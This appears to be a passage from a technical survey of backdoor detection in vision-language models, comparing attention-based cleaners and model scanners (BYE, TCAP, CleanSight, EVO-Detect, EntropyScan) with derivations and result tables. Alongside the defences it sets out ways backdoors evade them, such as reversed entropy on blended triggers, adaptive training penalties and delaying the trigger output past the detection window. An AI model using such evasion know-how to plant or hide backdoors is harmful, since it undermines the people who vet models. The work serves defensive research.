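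In that case entropy separated clean from poisoned samples almost perfectly, but the blended images had the higher entropy, the opposite of what BYE assumes. *TCAP* notes that this sometimes happens with blended images. Discarding the high-entropy group would have removed 86% of the poisoned samples and at most a few dozen clean ones. The same calculation shows a similar reversal for warped images on LLaVA-NeXT, where the high-entropy group contained 349 poisoned samples and about 20 clean ones.

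A defender might therefore prefer to discard the smaller group, assuming that most of the data is clean. This rule would have picked the right group for patches on InternVL2.5 and for blended and warped images on LLaVA-NeXT. It would have failed for patches on both newer models, because the smaller group there contained few or almost none of the poisoned samples.

BYE still weakened blended-trigger attacks on some datasets. On PhD, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to expose hallucinations, cleaning with BYE cut the attack success rate on InternVL2.5 from 85% to 14%. On SEED-Bench, a general question set, the rate for Qwen3-VL fell from 97% to 47%. Both models would still be unsafe to use, but the results suggest that blended triggers can lower entropy under some conditions.

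### Why a trigger across the whole image need not lower entropy

*TCAP* explains the failures on global triggers with a bound on entropy. As before, let m be the share of attention that goes to the image. Let n be the number of visual tokens and k the number that the trigger covers. Suppose the model places all of its image attention on the trigger. The entropy is then highest when the k tokens share that attention equally, with a weight of m/k each:

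H ≤ −k · (m/k) · ln(m/k) = m ln(k/m)

A blended image covers every token, so k equals n and the limit rises to m ln(n/m). If the weights are first divided by m, the two limits become ln k and ln n. The black square touches four tokens on LLaVA-1.5, so entropy cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, while the limit for a blended image is ln 576, or 6.36. Four scattered squares of the same size would have a limit of ln 16, or 2.77, which is still low. This is consistent with BYE's fairly good results against several patches at once.

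The limit for global triggers is the maximum entropy for any image, with or without a trigger, so it allows the entropy of a blended image to be high, low or the same as before.

TCAP gets from the limits to a prediction by assuming that the model distributes its attention to extract as much of the trigger as possible. Under this assumption, attention falls only on the patch when the trigger is a patch, and evenly across the whole image when the trigger is blended in. But a real model only has to recognise that the trigger is present, and a few squares with a clear piece of the blended picture may be enough for that. The heat maps from Zhang and colleagues support this objection, because attention in LLaVA-1.5 still spiked in particular regions when the triggers were global. At least one model therefore departs from perfectly even attention, but this evidence is still compatible with the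 weaker conclusion that a global trigger need not lower entropy.

The argument also assumes that m stays fixed, but triggers can change it. Zhang and colleagues found that triggered images shifted the model's attention from the text to the image in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5. If entropy is computed from the raw weights, as BYE's formula indicates, such a shift can raise the entropy even while attention within the image becomes more concentrated. Suppose a clean image gets 30% of the attention, with a normalised entropy of 4.96, while a triggered image gets 60%, half of it on four patch tokens and the rest spread evenly over the other 572. The triggered image's normalised entropy is lower, at 4.56, but its raw entropy is 3.04, compared with 1.85 for the clean image. BYE would then discard the clean sample and keep the poisoned one. This may partly explain the reversals on LLaVA-NeXT, though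 nobody appears to have tested it.

The bound does not explain why BYE failed against patches on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. A patch covers a small part of the image in any model, so by this argument attention entropy should be low in all of them. *TCAP* says that recent, more capable models do not necessarily show attention collapse, but does not explain why.

One possible cause is that the model no longer has to attend to the patch to detect it. The squares exchange information inside the vision encoder, and the tokens do so again in each layer of the language model. By the time the model starts its answer, other tokens may carry information about the trigger, and attention to those tokens would not be concentrated on the patch. Another possible cause is that BYE averages all the heads in a layer, which could hide the signal because TCAP found that only a few heads respond strongly to a trigger.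 But BYE also averages the heads on InternVL2.5, where it works, so averaging alone cannot account for the difference. Attention maps of LLaVA-NeXT on patched images, like those that Jiang and colleagues drew for the older models, would help show whether attention never reaches the patch or whether the average hides it.

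## Which attention statistics catch triggers that entropy misses?

BYE measures how a model distributes attention within the image, so its success depends on how much of the image the trigger covers. Three methods from 2026 also measure how much attention the image gets in total, compared with the text. *TCAP* uses this total to clean training sets, and CleanSight, by Zhang and colleagues, uses it to screen inputs at run time. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced EVO-Detect, which cleans training sets by tracking the model as it generates the first few tokens of its answer.

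### Attention shares

TCAP divides the prompt into system text, image and question. The system text consists of the standing instructions and the marker tokens that the chat format puts around every message. For each head, TCAP adds up the attention on each part when the model computes the first token of its answer, which gives three shares that sum to 1.

Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the system text, 30% to the image and 20% to the question. With a trigger in the image, the shares might become 15%, 70% and 15%. A patch and a blended picture can both cause this shift, because the image share is the sum over all the visual tokens, regardless of which ones get the weight.

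The TCAP paper reports such shifts in a few heads, mostly in the deeper layers. Some heads moved attention from the system text to the image, and others did the reverse. The paper suggests that the first group picks up the trigger and bypasses the instructions, while the second keeps the output coherent. The method doesn't depend on this conjecture, since it needs only the shifts themselves.

TCAP looks for the shifts in the system share alone, because an attacker can alter the image and the question but not the system text. Since the shares sum to 1, the system share must fall whenever the image and question together gain attention, so it can respond to both image and text triggers. It cannot register attention that only moves from the question to the image, because the system share then stays the same.

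### From shares to flagged samples

TCAP starts as BYE does, by fine-tuning the model on the whole suspect set and running every sample through it. It then works in five steps:

1. For each head, fit mixtures of one to five Gaussians to the system shares of all the samples. Keep the number of Gaussians that gives the best balance between fit and simplicity.
2. Split the Gaussians into a minority group, which may be the poisoned samples, and a background group. Compute a separation score, which is 1 divided by the area where the two groups overlap.
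3. Select the ten heads with the highest scores from the last eight layers.
4. Let each selected head vote against every sample that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to that head's minority group.
5. Combine the votes, and remove each sample that is more likely than not to be poisoned.

The method compares each sample with the rest of the set, without a clean baseline, and assumes that the unusual minority is poisoned. Unlike BYE, it doesn't assume whether a trigger raises or lowers the statistic.

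TCAP's last step uses Dawid and Skene's 1979 model for combining judgments from fallible observers. It alternates between estimating which samples are poisoned and estimating how often each head is wrong, until the estimates settle. Suppose 10% of the samples are poisoned. Head A votes against 95% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the clean ones, while head B votes against 60% and 30%. A sample that only A votes against has a 55% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1% for a sample that only B votes against. A simple vote count would treat the two samples alike. The calculation assumes that heads make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they belong to the same network.

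The table gives TCAP's F1 at a 10% poisoning rate. Every row uses the ScienceQA dataset except the last, which uses the PhD dataset and has a particular sentence structure as the trigger.

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.4 |
| Blended | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Stripes | 92.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| Warping | 99.2 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| FTrojan (frequencies) | 85.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
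| Text: the prefix "Hello!" | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Text: sentence structure | 87.6 | 93.0 | 99.9 |

BYE never scored above 17.3 in the same tests with the four image triggers other than the patch. Cleaning with TCAP also disabled most of the backdoors. For blended triggers, tested on three models with five datasets each, the attack success rate after cleaning was below 7% in 14 of the 15 cases and 15.6% for Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA. The sentence-structure trigger still worked 24% of the time on InternVL2.5.

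### How much depends on the choice of heads

The researchers also changed one part of TCAP at a time and measured F1 on blended triggers:

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Average over all heads in each layer | 43.0 | 22.3 | 15.3 |
| Heads from any layer | 67.2 | 31.9 | 11.0 |
| Always two Gaussians | 65.6 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| Plain average of the votes | 51.7 | 63.1 | 63.0 |

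Without head selection, F1 falls to between 15 and 43. On Qwen3-VL it is lower than the 18.2 that flagging the entire dataset would score. So TCAP's success comes at least as much from finding the right heads as from replacing entropy with attention shares. Nobody seems to have tried entropy with the same head selection, which would show how much each change contributes.

The figures for using any layer are less certain. F1 on blended triggers is 31.9 in the table but 89.9 in a separate test of the same change. The default scores in that test match those for LLaVA-NeXT, so the two results appear to conflict.

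TCAP is also sensitive to the number of heads used. With stripes as the trigger, F1 was 1.4 for four or six heads, 62.1 for eight, 89.7 for ten and 79.7 for twelve. A defender has no labels to help choose the best number. The result for six heads is odd because those heads had the highest separation scores. Judging from the precision and recall, they flagged roughly 230 samples, of which only about six were poisoned.

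The formula for the separation score may be the cause. It weights each group by its size, so the overlap cannot exceed the minority group's share of the data. A meaningless group of 1% of the samples therefore scores at least 100, even if it lies entirely inside the background, while a genuine group of 10% with an overlap of 0.02 scores only 50. Dividing the overlap by the minority group's share would remove this bias towards small groups.

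TCAP also lacks a minimum separation score, which BYE uses to conclude that no layer is informative. It always takes the ten best heads, so it may flag an unusual minority even in a clean dataset. Poisoned samples also become harder to find at lower poisoning rates. On LLaVA-NeXT, reducing the rate from 10% to 5% lowered F1 for stripes from 90 to 82, although patches still scored 100. TCAP was not tested below 5%, but in the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, text and blended triggers still worked at about 1%.

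### Distance from clean inputs

CleanSight compares each input with about 200 inputs that the defender knows to be clean. It handles one input at a time, so it cannot look for a minority in a dataset. Its statistic is the ratio of the last token's attention on the image to its attention on the question, computed for each head. If a head gives 30% to the image and 20% to the question, the ratio is 1.5. If a trigger changes the shares to 60% and 10%, the ratio rises to 6.

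The ratio changes when attention moves between the question and the image, a shift that TCAP's system share can miss. But if the system text takes attention from both in equal proportion, only the system share changes.

Zhang and colleagues chose the layers with a test from *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The test blocks attention between image tokens and question tokens in part of the network and measures how much worse the model's answers become. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image starts to influence the text at around layer 10, and the influence is strongest in layers 12 to 14. CleanSight uses layers 10, 11 and 12, which have 32 heads each, so it computes 96 ratios for every input.

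To combine them, CleanSight uses a whitened distance. For each ratio sₖ, it computes the mean μₖ and the standard deviation σₖ over the clean inputs. The distance of a new input is then

d = √( Σₖ ((sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)² )

Dividing by σₖ puts all heads on the same scale, so a head whose ratio normally varies a lot does not dominate the sum. Full whitening would also correct for heads whose ratios rise and fall together, but CleanSight only rescales.

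If the 96 ratios were independent and normally distributed, a typical clean input would have a distance of about 9.8, and 1% of clean inputs would exceed 11.5. A trigger that raised the ratio in one head by ten standard deviations and left the other 95 alone would increase the distance to about 14, well above the range of clean inputs. If CleanSight averaged the rescaled ratios instead, the same change would move the average by only one of its own standard deviations. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that separate ratios for each head distinguished triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly from layer 10 to layer 24, and more reliably than ratios averaged over heads.

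Real heads are correlated, so the figure of 11.5 does not apply. CleanSight sets its cut-off at the 99th percentile of the distances among the clean inputs. With 200 inputs, the two or three most unusual ones determine the cut-off, so the false alarm rate can differ from the intended 1%. In tests at several poisoning rates, it was between 1% and 7%.

### What CleanSight detects and removes

Most of the tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B with half of the training data poisoned. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates with three triggers, which were a patch, a blended picture and ISSBA, an almost invisible trigger that differs from image to image. CleanSight detected all triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 10% and at least 97% of them at 1%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data produced no working backdoor.

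When CleanSight flags an input, it also tries to disable the trigger. If any head in layer 12 gives a visual token more than 0.0001 of its attention, CleanSight blocks attention to that token in all later layers. This cut-off is so low that CleanSight probably blocks most of the image. A head that spread just 10% of its attention evenly over the 576 visual tokens would give each one 0.00017. The model can still answer because it has already taken in much of the image by then. Even when Zhang and colleagues applied the blocking to every input, the patch-backdoor model's score on clean questions fell only from about 63 to 52. A cut-off ten times higher also stopped almost all attacks.

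Across six attacks and four datasets, CleanSight reduced the attack success rate from 92–100% to below 5%. Scores on clean inputs usually dropped only slightly, but on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 for one of the attacks.

By the middle layers, visual tokens outside the patch probably carry the trigger's information too. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed a random 90% of the visual tokens instead of those with high attention, and the patch backdoor still worked every time. If only the nine or so tokens under the patch carried the trigger, random removal would have deleted all of them more than a third of the time. The result supports one possible reason for BYE's failure on newer models, which is that a model can detect a patch without attending to it.

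CleanSight does work on one of those newer models, Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues report that, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of all three triggers from 100% to 0% and made answers to clean questions at most slightly worse. The training differed from that in the BYE tests, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a patch can change the balance of attention between image and question in a model where entropy detects triggers poorly.

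All the triggers in these tests were in the image. A text trigger in the question might also change the ratio, probably by lowering it, and the distance would include that change because it counts deviations in both directions. But blocking visual tokens would not remove the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how CleanSight works. In three versions, the attacker added a penalty during training to keep the ratios normal, keep the distance normal, or spread attention evenly over the image. CleanSight still caught at least 92% of triggered inputs, and no attack succeeded more than 7.4% of the time after the blocking. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that a backdoor cannot work without redirecting attention. The detector uses only the ratios, so an attacker who had made them normal would have escaped detection. The penalties evidently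 did not achieve their aim, but a stronger one might.

### The first five tokens of the answer

TCAP and BYE read attention once, at the start of the answer. EVO-Detect follows the first five output tokens, because Huang and colleagues expect a backdoor to influence the model for as long as it is writing the attacker's text. At each step they take three measurements from the last layer, averaged over its heads:

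- the share of attention that goes to the image
- the entropy of the attention row
- the similarity between this row and the row at the previous step

EVO-Detect also measures how much the output depends on the text and on the image. At every step, it computes next-token probabilities from the full input, from the text alone and from the image alone. It compares these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common.

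A patch backdoor should still produce the attacker's phrase when the text is missing, but not when the image is missing. A text backdoor should do the reverse. A bimodal backdoor is disabled if either input is removed, so each removal should change the output sharply. EVO-Detect measures the difference between the effects of the two removals and, for bimodal triggers, also measures how the two inputs interact.

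Clean samples also differ in how much they depend on the image, so EVO-Detect computes a baseline from 64 of them by taking the median of each measurement at each step. A suspect sample's deviation is its average absolute difference from those medians over the five steps.

A noisy or unusual picture can deviate without being poisoned. To allow for this, the defender also collects control samples with harmless disturbances and finds the 90th percentile of each deviation among them. If a sample's deviation is m and the control level is c, its contribution to the score is

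T = max(0, m − γc) / c

where γ is a safety margin of at least 1 and there is an upper limit on T. With γ = 1 and a control level of 0.2, a deviation of 0.15 contributes nothing and one of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The final score is a weighted average, with half the weight on the attention measurements and half on the output measurements. EVO-Detect removes samples that score above the 90th percentile of the controls. About one in ten samples that resemble the controls would therefore be lost.

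### Results on triggers that need both inputs

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5 on four datasets. Their bimodal attack optimises an image trigger and a text trigger together, and trains the model to answer normally when only one trigger is present. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, after fine-tuning on the cleaned data.

| Cleaning method | Image triggers | Text triggers | Bimodal triggers |
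|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The models cleaned with EVO-Detect also did almost as well on ordinary inputs as the uncleaned ones, averaging 74.4 against 74.9. Samples with only half of a bimodal trigger got scores close to those of clean samples, as they should.

Results were weaker than average on ScienceQA, where bimodal triggers still worked 14.2% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 9.2% on InternVL2.5. If the average weights every dataset and model equally, these triggers worked about 3% of the time on the other three datasets.

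The scores for the older methods need more caution because other studies report better ones. Huang and colleagues found that the patch attack still worked on InternVL2.5 83.5% of the time after they cleaned ScienceQA with BYE. Rong and colleagues had reported 9.0% for the same model and dataset, and when the TCAP researchers retested BYE in that setting, it found 96% of the poisoned samples. For TCAP on Qwen3-VL and ScienceQA, with a fixed text phrase as the trigger, the TCAP researchers report an F1 of 100, while Huang and colleagues report 81.0. Differences in the triggers or training may explain some of these gaps, but EVO-Detect's lead over BYE and TCAP is probably smaller than the table suggests. There are no other measurements to check the scores for bimodal triggers against.

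The number of output tokens matters a great deal. On Qwen3-VL and ScienceQA, F1 changed as follows:

| Output tokens | Image trigger | Text trigger | Bimodal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 96.6 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| 7 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 83.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a single snapshot of attention is a poor basis for detection. But TCAP also uses a single snapshot and reports an F1 above 80 for every trigger tested. EVO-Detect averages over all the heads in a layer, the same step that ruined TCAP's performance in the ablation. This averaging may be partly why EVO-Detect needs five tokens. Nobody has yet combined selected heads with several output tokens.

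Comparison with controls improves detection as much as the choice of measurements does. In a separate run with patch, text and bimodal triggers, the attention measurements alone gave an average F1 of 42.3 over five tokens, and the output measurements alone 41.4. Using both raised F1 to 68.2, and adding the comparison with clean and control samples raised it to 88.9. The comparison helped more for bimodal triggers, raising F1 from 54.6 to 83.3.

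An attacker can try to evade the five-token window by having the model start with normal text. When Huang and colleagues delayed the output of a bimodal backdoor by seven tokens, the attack still worked 43.3% of the time after cleaning. Extending the window to twelve tokens reduced this to 3.3%, although F1 was only 71.9. The defender does not know how long the delay is, and a longer window takes longer to check. Even with five tokens, EVO-Detect takes about 4 seconds per sample, twice as long as BYE or TCAP. At that rate, 6,000 samples take nearly seven hours.

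### When there is no trigger to observe

TCAP and EVO-Detect need the poisoned training data, and CleanSight needs an input that contains the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has neither. Guo and colleagues adapted TCAP to test whole models, scoring each model by the share of its training samples that TCAP flags, but this still required the poisoned data. Even with that data, F1 was about 90 for patch triggers and only between 7 and 30 for BadToken, a token-level attack.

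Running CleanSight on clean images would not reveal whether a model has a backdoor. CleanSight takes its baseline from the suspect model's own behaviour on clean inputs, so it would flag roughly 1% of clean images either way. If backdoor training had changed attention on every image, the baseline would already include that change. Detecting such a change requires a baseline from a different model, such as the developer's official release, which EntropyScan uses.

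## How does EntropyScan test a whole model against a benign reference?

EntropyScan uses a benign reference model as its baseline, so it needs neither a triggered input nor a poisoned training set. Ge and colleagues run the suspect and reference models on the same clean images and compute one entropy per image for each model. They then measure how far the suspect model's entropies are from the reference model's usual range.

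### What the defender has

In Ge and colleagues' scenario, a defender has downloaded a finished model, such as a version of LLaVA-1.5 that a stranger fine-tuned, and wants to know whether to use it. The defender needs only the weights of the suspect model and the reference, plus 200 clean images, which Ge and colleagues took from the validation part of COCO 2017, a public collection of everyday photographs. The images need no labels because EntropyScan never checks whether an answer is right. The method also doesn't need known backdoored models to learn from, and it tests each suspect model separately.

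The two models must share an architecture because the highest possible entropy depends on the number of visual tokens. The maximum is 0.9983 for LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. A model that compressed its images to 144 tokens could not exceed 0.9931, and its entropies would differ from LLaVA-1.5's for that reason alone.

### From an image to one entropy

EntropyScan treats both models in the same way:

1. Give the model an image and a prompt, and let it write an answer. At each generation step, record the last token's attention row in every head of layer 0.
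2. Keep the weights on the visual tokens and divide them by their sum.
3. Compute the Tsallis entropy with q = 2 for each head and each step.
4. Average over all heads and steps.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in layer 0. If an answer has 20 tokens, the average for that image covers 640 entropies. After 200 images, the defender has 200 averages for the suspect and 200 for the reference.

Ge and colleagues measure attention at layer 0 because the language model first combines image and text there. They expect later layers to obscure any trace a backdoor leaves in that layer.

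EntropyScan measures entropy in layer 0, where tokens have not yet exchanged information, so the query comes from the last token alone and each key from one visual token. The division in step 2 removes the influence of the other text. The entropy at any one step therefore depends only on the visual tokens, the layer's query and key matrices, the last token, and the distance between that token and the image.

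At the first step, the last token belongs to the fixed ending of the prompt and is the same for every image. At later steps, it is the token the model has just generated. Backdoor training can therefore change the entropy on clean images in three ways. It can alter the visual tokens through the vision encoder or the projector, alter the matrices in layer 0, as LoRA fine-tuning often does, or change the words of the answer, which then produce different queries. Changes to deeper layers affect the entropy only if they change the answer.

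### From entropies to a verdict

Let H(x) be the average entropy for image x, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reference model's 200 values. EntropyScan converts the values of both models into z-scores, which give the distance from the reference's mean in standard deviations:

Z(x) = (H(x) − μ) / σ

It then finds the median m of the reference model's z-scores and computes, for each image in each model, the absolute distance from that median:

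s(x) = |Z(x) − m|

The result is two sets of 200 distances. The reference has distances too, because its own entropy varies from picture to picture.

In the last step, Ge and colleagues compare the two sets of distances by moving a cut-off through all possible values. At each value, they compute the share of the suspect's distances that lie above the cut-off, and the same share for the reference. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve is the per-model AUC. They classify the suspect as backdoored if its AUC is 0.8 or more.

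In medical testing, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher test result than a randomly chosen patient without it (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026, *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*). EntropyScan replaces the sick patients with images run through the suspect model and the healthy patients with images run through the reference. With 200 images there are 40,000 pairs of distances, and EntropyScan flags the suspect if its distance is larger in at least 32,000 of them, counting ties as half. A suspect identical to the reference has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

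All the suspect's images count as "positive" whether or not the suspect has a backdoor, so the per-model AUC measures how different the suspect is from the benign reference, not how often the detector is right.

Converting to z-scores doesn't affect the verdict. EntropyScan subtracts the same μ and divides by the same σ for both models, so the conversion rescales all 400 distances equally and leaves their order unchanged. A defender could skip the conversion and use |H(x) − median| directly. The median does matter, because a different centre would change which images count as far away.

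### A worked example

Suppose the defender has only five images, on which the reference model's entropies are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, with a median of 0.94. Suspect A's entropy is 0.05 lower than the reference's on every image, and suspect B's is 0.06 lower. The table leaves out the z-scores. The "wins" are how many of the reference's five distances the suspect's distance exceeds, with each tie counting as half a win.

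| Reference entropy | Distance | A: entropy | A: distance | A: wins | B: entropy | B: distance | B: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 5 |
| 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 2 |

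Suspect A wins 19 of 25 comparisons, for an AUC of 0.76, and passes. Suspect B wins 21, for an AUC of 0.84, and EntropyScan flags it.

These changes are sizable. On the middle image, suspect B's entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.88, or from about 17 effective tokens to 8. Suspect A's entropy falls to 0.89, or 9 effective tokens, but suspect A still passes.

The last row shows why. Suspect A's entropy changed as much on the fifth image as on the others, but the reference's entropy there was unusually high. The drop brought the suspect's entropy close to the median, so EntropyScan scores this image as the suspect's most normal.

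### What a threshold of 0.8 means

The shift needed to reach 0.8 with many images is easy to derive if both models' entropies follow normal distributions with the same spread and their means differ by d standard deviations.

The ordinary AUC, which compares the values themselves and not their distances from a median, is a good place to start. Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, use it to measure how well people tell words they have studied from new ones. If the scores for new words have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those for studied words have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

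AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With equal spread, σ is 1. Writing d for the shift and p for the result gives

p = Φ(d / √2)

EntropyScan compares absolute distances. Let X be a random score from the reference and Y one from the suspect, both measured from the reference's median in standard deviations, and suppose the shift is upward. The suspect wins if |Y| > |X|, which is the same as Y² > X², or

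(Y − X)(Y + X) > 0

So the suspect wins when the difference and the sum have the same sign. Both are normal with mean d and variance 2, so each is positive with probability p. They are also independent, because X and Y have equal variances. The chance that both are positive is p², and the chance that both are negative is (1 − p)². Therefore

per-model AUC = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.8 gives p = 0.887 and d = 1.71. By symmetry, the same result holds for a downward shift.

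| Shift in standard deviations | Ordinary AUC (p) | Per-model AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1.7 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

EntropyScan's threshold requires the suspect to differ from its reference by 1.7 standard deviations, which is large by most standards. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, cites the usual benchmarks in psychology, which are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, though he warns that they are arbitrary. A shift of 0.8 would give a per-model AUC of only 0.59. The difference in height between men and women is a closer comparison. It is about 2.0 standard deviations, which makes a random man taller than a random woman in about 92% of pairs.

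Even at the threshold, the two models' entropies overlap too much for a single image to distinguish the models. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, give the overlap of two normal distributions with equal spread as 2Φ(−d/2), which is 39% for a shift of d = 1.7.

The figure of 1.7 is only a guide because it depends on the shape of the distributions. Perugini and colleagues point out that a standardised shift and an AUC-type measure carry the same information only when the scores are normal and equally spread. Entropies close to a ceiling of 0.9983 may well be skewed. If the reference's scores were spread evenly over an interval, EntropyScan would flag a suspect at a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations. This fits the worked example, where suspect A passed with a shift of 1.8 and suspect B was flagged with a shift of 2.1. If most scores lay near the ceiling, with an exponential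 tail of lower ones, a drop of 1.1 standard deviations would be enough to flag a suspect, while a rise would have to be about 1.5.

The threshold also depends on how varied the images are, because the shift is measured in standard deviations of the reference's entropy across images. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the entropy by 0.03 on every image. With a varied set of photographs and a standard deviation of 0.03, the shift is 1.0 and the AUC is 0.64, so the model passes. With a more uniform set and a standard deviation of 0.015, the shift is 2.0 and the AUC is 0.86, so the same model fails.

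When Ge and colleagues replaced COCO 2017 with other image sets, the average AUC rose only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91 with COCO 2014 and 0.90 with Objects365. But all three are broad collections of ordinary photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would perform with a narrow set, such as chest X-rays. A defender who tests a medical model on medical images would probably have to set a new threshold.

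Ge and colleagues fixed the threshold of 0.8 in advance rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of false alarms. Medical researchers often treat an AUC of 0.8 as a sign of good discrimination, and Emir and colleagues use it as their baseline for that reason. But that convention concerns how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones, and it gives no reason to think that a difference of this size from the reference separates backdoored models from benign ones.

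### Shifts in either direction

EntropyScan uses absolute distances, so it does not distinguish between attention that became more concentrated and attention that became more spread out. In the worked example, if suspect B's entropies rose by 0.06 instead of falling, three would reach the ceiling of 0.9983 and the other two would be 0.96 and 0.98. The AUC would still be 0.84 because it depends only on the order of the distances.

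This is a sensible precaution, because BYE's assumption of low entropy failed with blended triggers on LLaVA-NeXT. EntropyScan can also detect a mixed change. If a backdoor raised the entropy by two standard deviations on half of the images and lowered it by two on the other half, the per-model AUC would be 0.86, while an ordinary AUC would be 0.5.

The precaution has a cost in sensitivity when all the images move the same way. An ordinary AUC reaches 0.8 at a shift of 1.2 standard deviations instead of 1.7. In the worked example, suspect A would score 0.88 on a test for lower entropy and would not pass. Small shifts suffer most. The formula can be rewritten as

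per-model AUC = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

and squaring a small number makes it much smaller. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the ordinary AUC by 0.14 but the per-model AUC by only 0.04.

Absolute distances also depend on the spread of the entropies. If the suspect's and reference's entropies are both normal with the same median, and the suspect's standard deviation is k times the reference's, the per-model AUC is (2/π)·arctan(k), which reaches 0.8 when k is about 3.

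A model whose entropies vary less than the reference's gets an AUC below 0.5. If its spread is a third of the reference's, the AUC is about 0.2. Such a model is as unusual as one with three times the reference's spread, but EntropyScan flags only models with AUCs of 0.8 or more, so it passes this one. A backdoor that made layer 0 respond nearly the same way to every picture could go unnoticed if the entropy stayed near the reference's median.

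### The number of images and the running time

Adding images makes the AUC estimate more precise but does not push it towards 1, because the AUC measures the size of a difference, which does not depend on how many images the defender uses.

A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error, which is the typical error due to the random choice of images. *The utility of angiopoietin-2*, a study of a blood test for patients with acute lung failure, used it to check whether 193 patients were enough. That study expected an AUC of 0.75 and calculated a standard error of 0.047. With n images for each model and a true AUC of A, the formula becomes

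SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). It assumes two independent groups. EntropyScan shows the same images to both models, so the results are approximate.

The table applies the formula to a suspect model exactly at the threshold. The last two columns come from a test by Ge and colleagues. One gives the average AUC for models backdoored with ShadowCast, an attack that makes almost invisible changes to whole images. The other gives the processing time.

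| Images | Standard error at AUC 0.8 | 95% range | Average AUC, ShadowCast | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.868 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.022 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.889 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.871 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.884 | 23.6 |

As expected, the average AUC has no upward trend. More images help only with models whose true AUC is near the 0.8 threshold. A model with a true AUC of 0.78 would score 0.8 or more, and so be judged "backdoored", about 19% of the time with 200 images and about 3% with 1,000. A model with a true AUC of 0.65 would almost certainly pass with either number of images, even if it contained a backdoor.

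A fixed threshold on the size of the difference avoids a problem with significance tests. Almost any fine-tune changes the weights a little, so a defender with enough images would eventually find a significant difference in every suspect. The per-model AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure for comparing two groups, divided by the number of pairs. With 200 images per model, any AUC above about 0.56, which corresponds to a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, would be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 images, 0.53 would be enough.

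In the main timing experiment, EntropyScan took only about 4.4 seconds on average to process 200 images, or 0.022 seconds per image, on a machine with four V100 graphics processors. It took 4.6 seconds on LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 4.2 and 4.4 seconds on four versions of Otter-3B, a smaller vision-language model. EntropyScan runs the models without computing gradients, which training and many trigger searches require. The defender can also store the reference's median and distances and reuse them for every suspect model of the same architecture.

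The timings probably cover very short answers, or only the first layer. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 9 trillion operations to process a prompt of 636 tokens. Four V100s working at their theoretical maximum would take 0.018 seconds to do this, leaving almost no time to generate text. A defender who lets the model generate full sentences should expect a longer wait, though still a short one compared with fine-tuning. Computing layer 0's attention at the first generation step requires only the vision encoder, the projector and layer 0, because that attention does not depend on the layers above.

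### Comparing the models image by image

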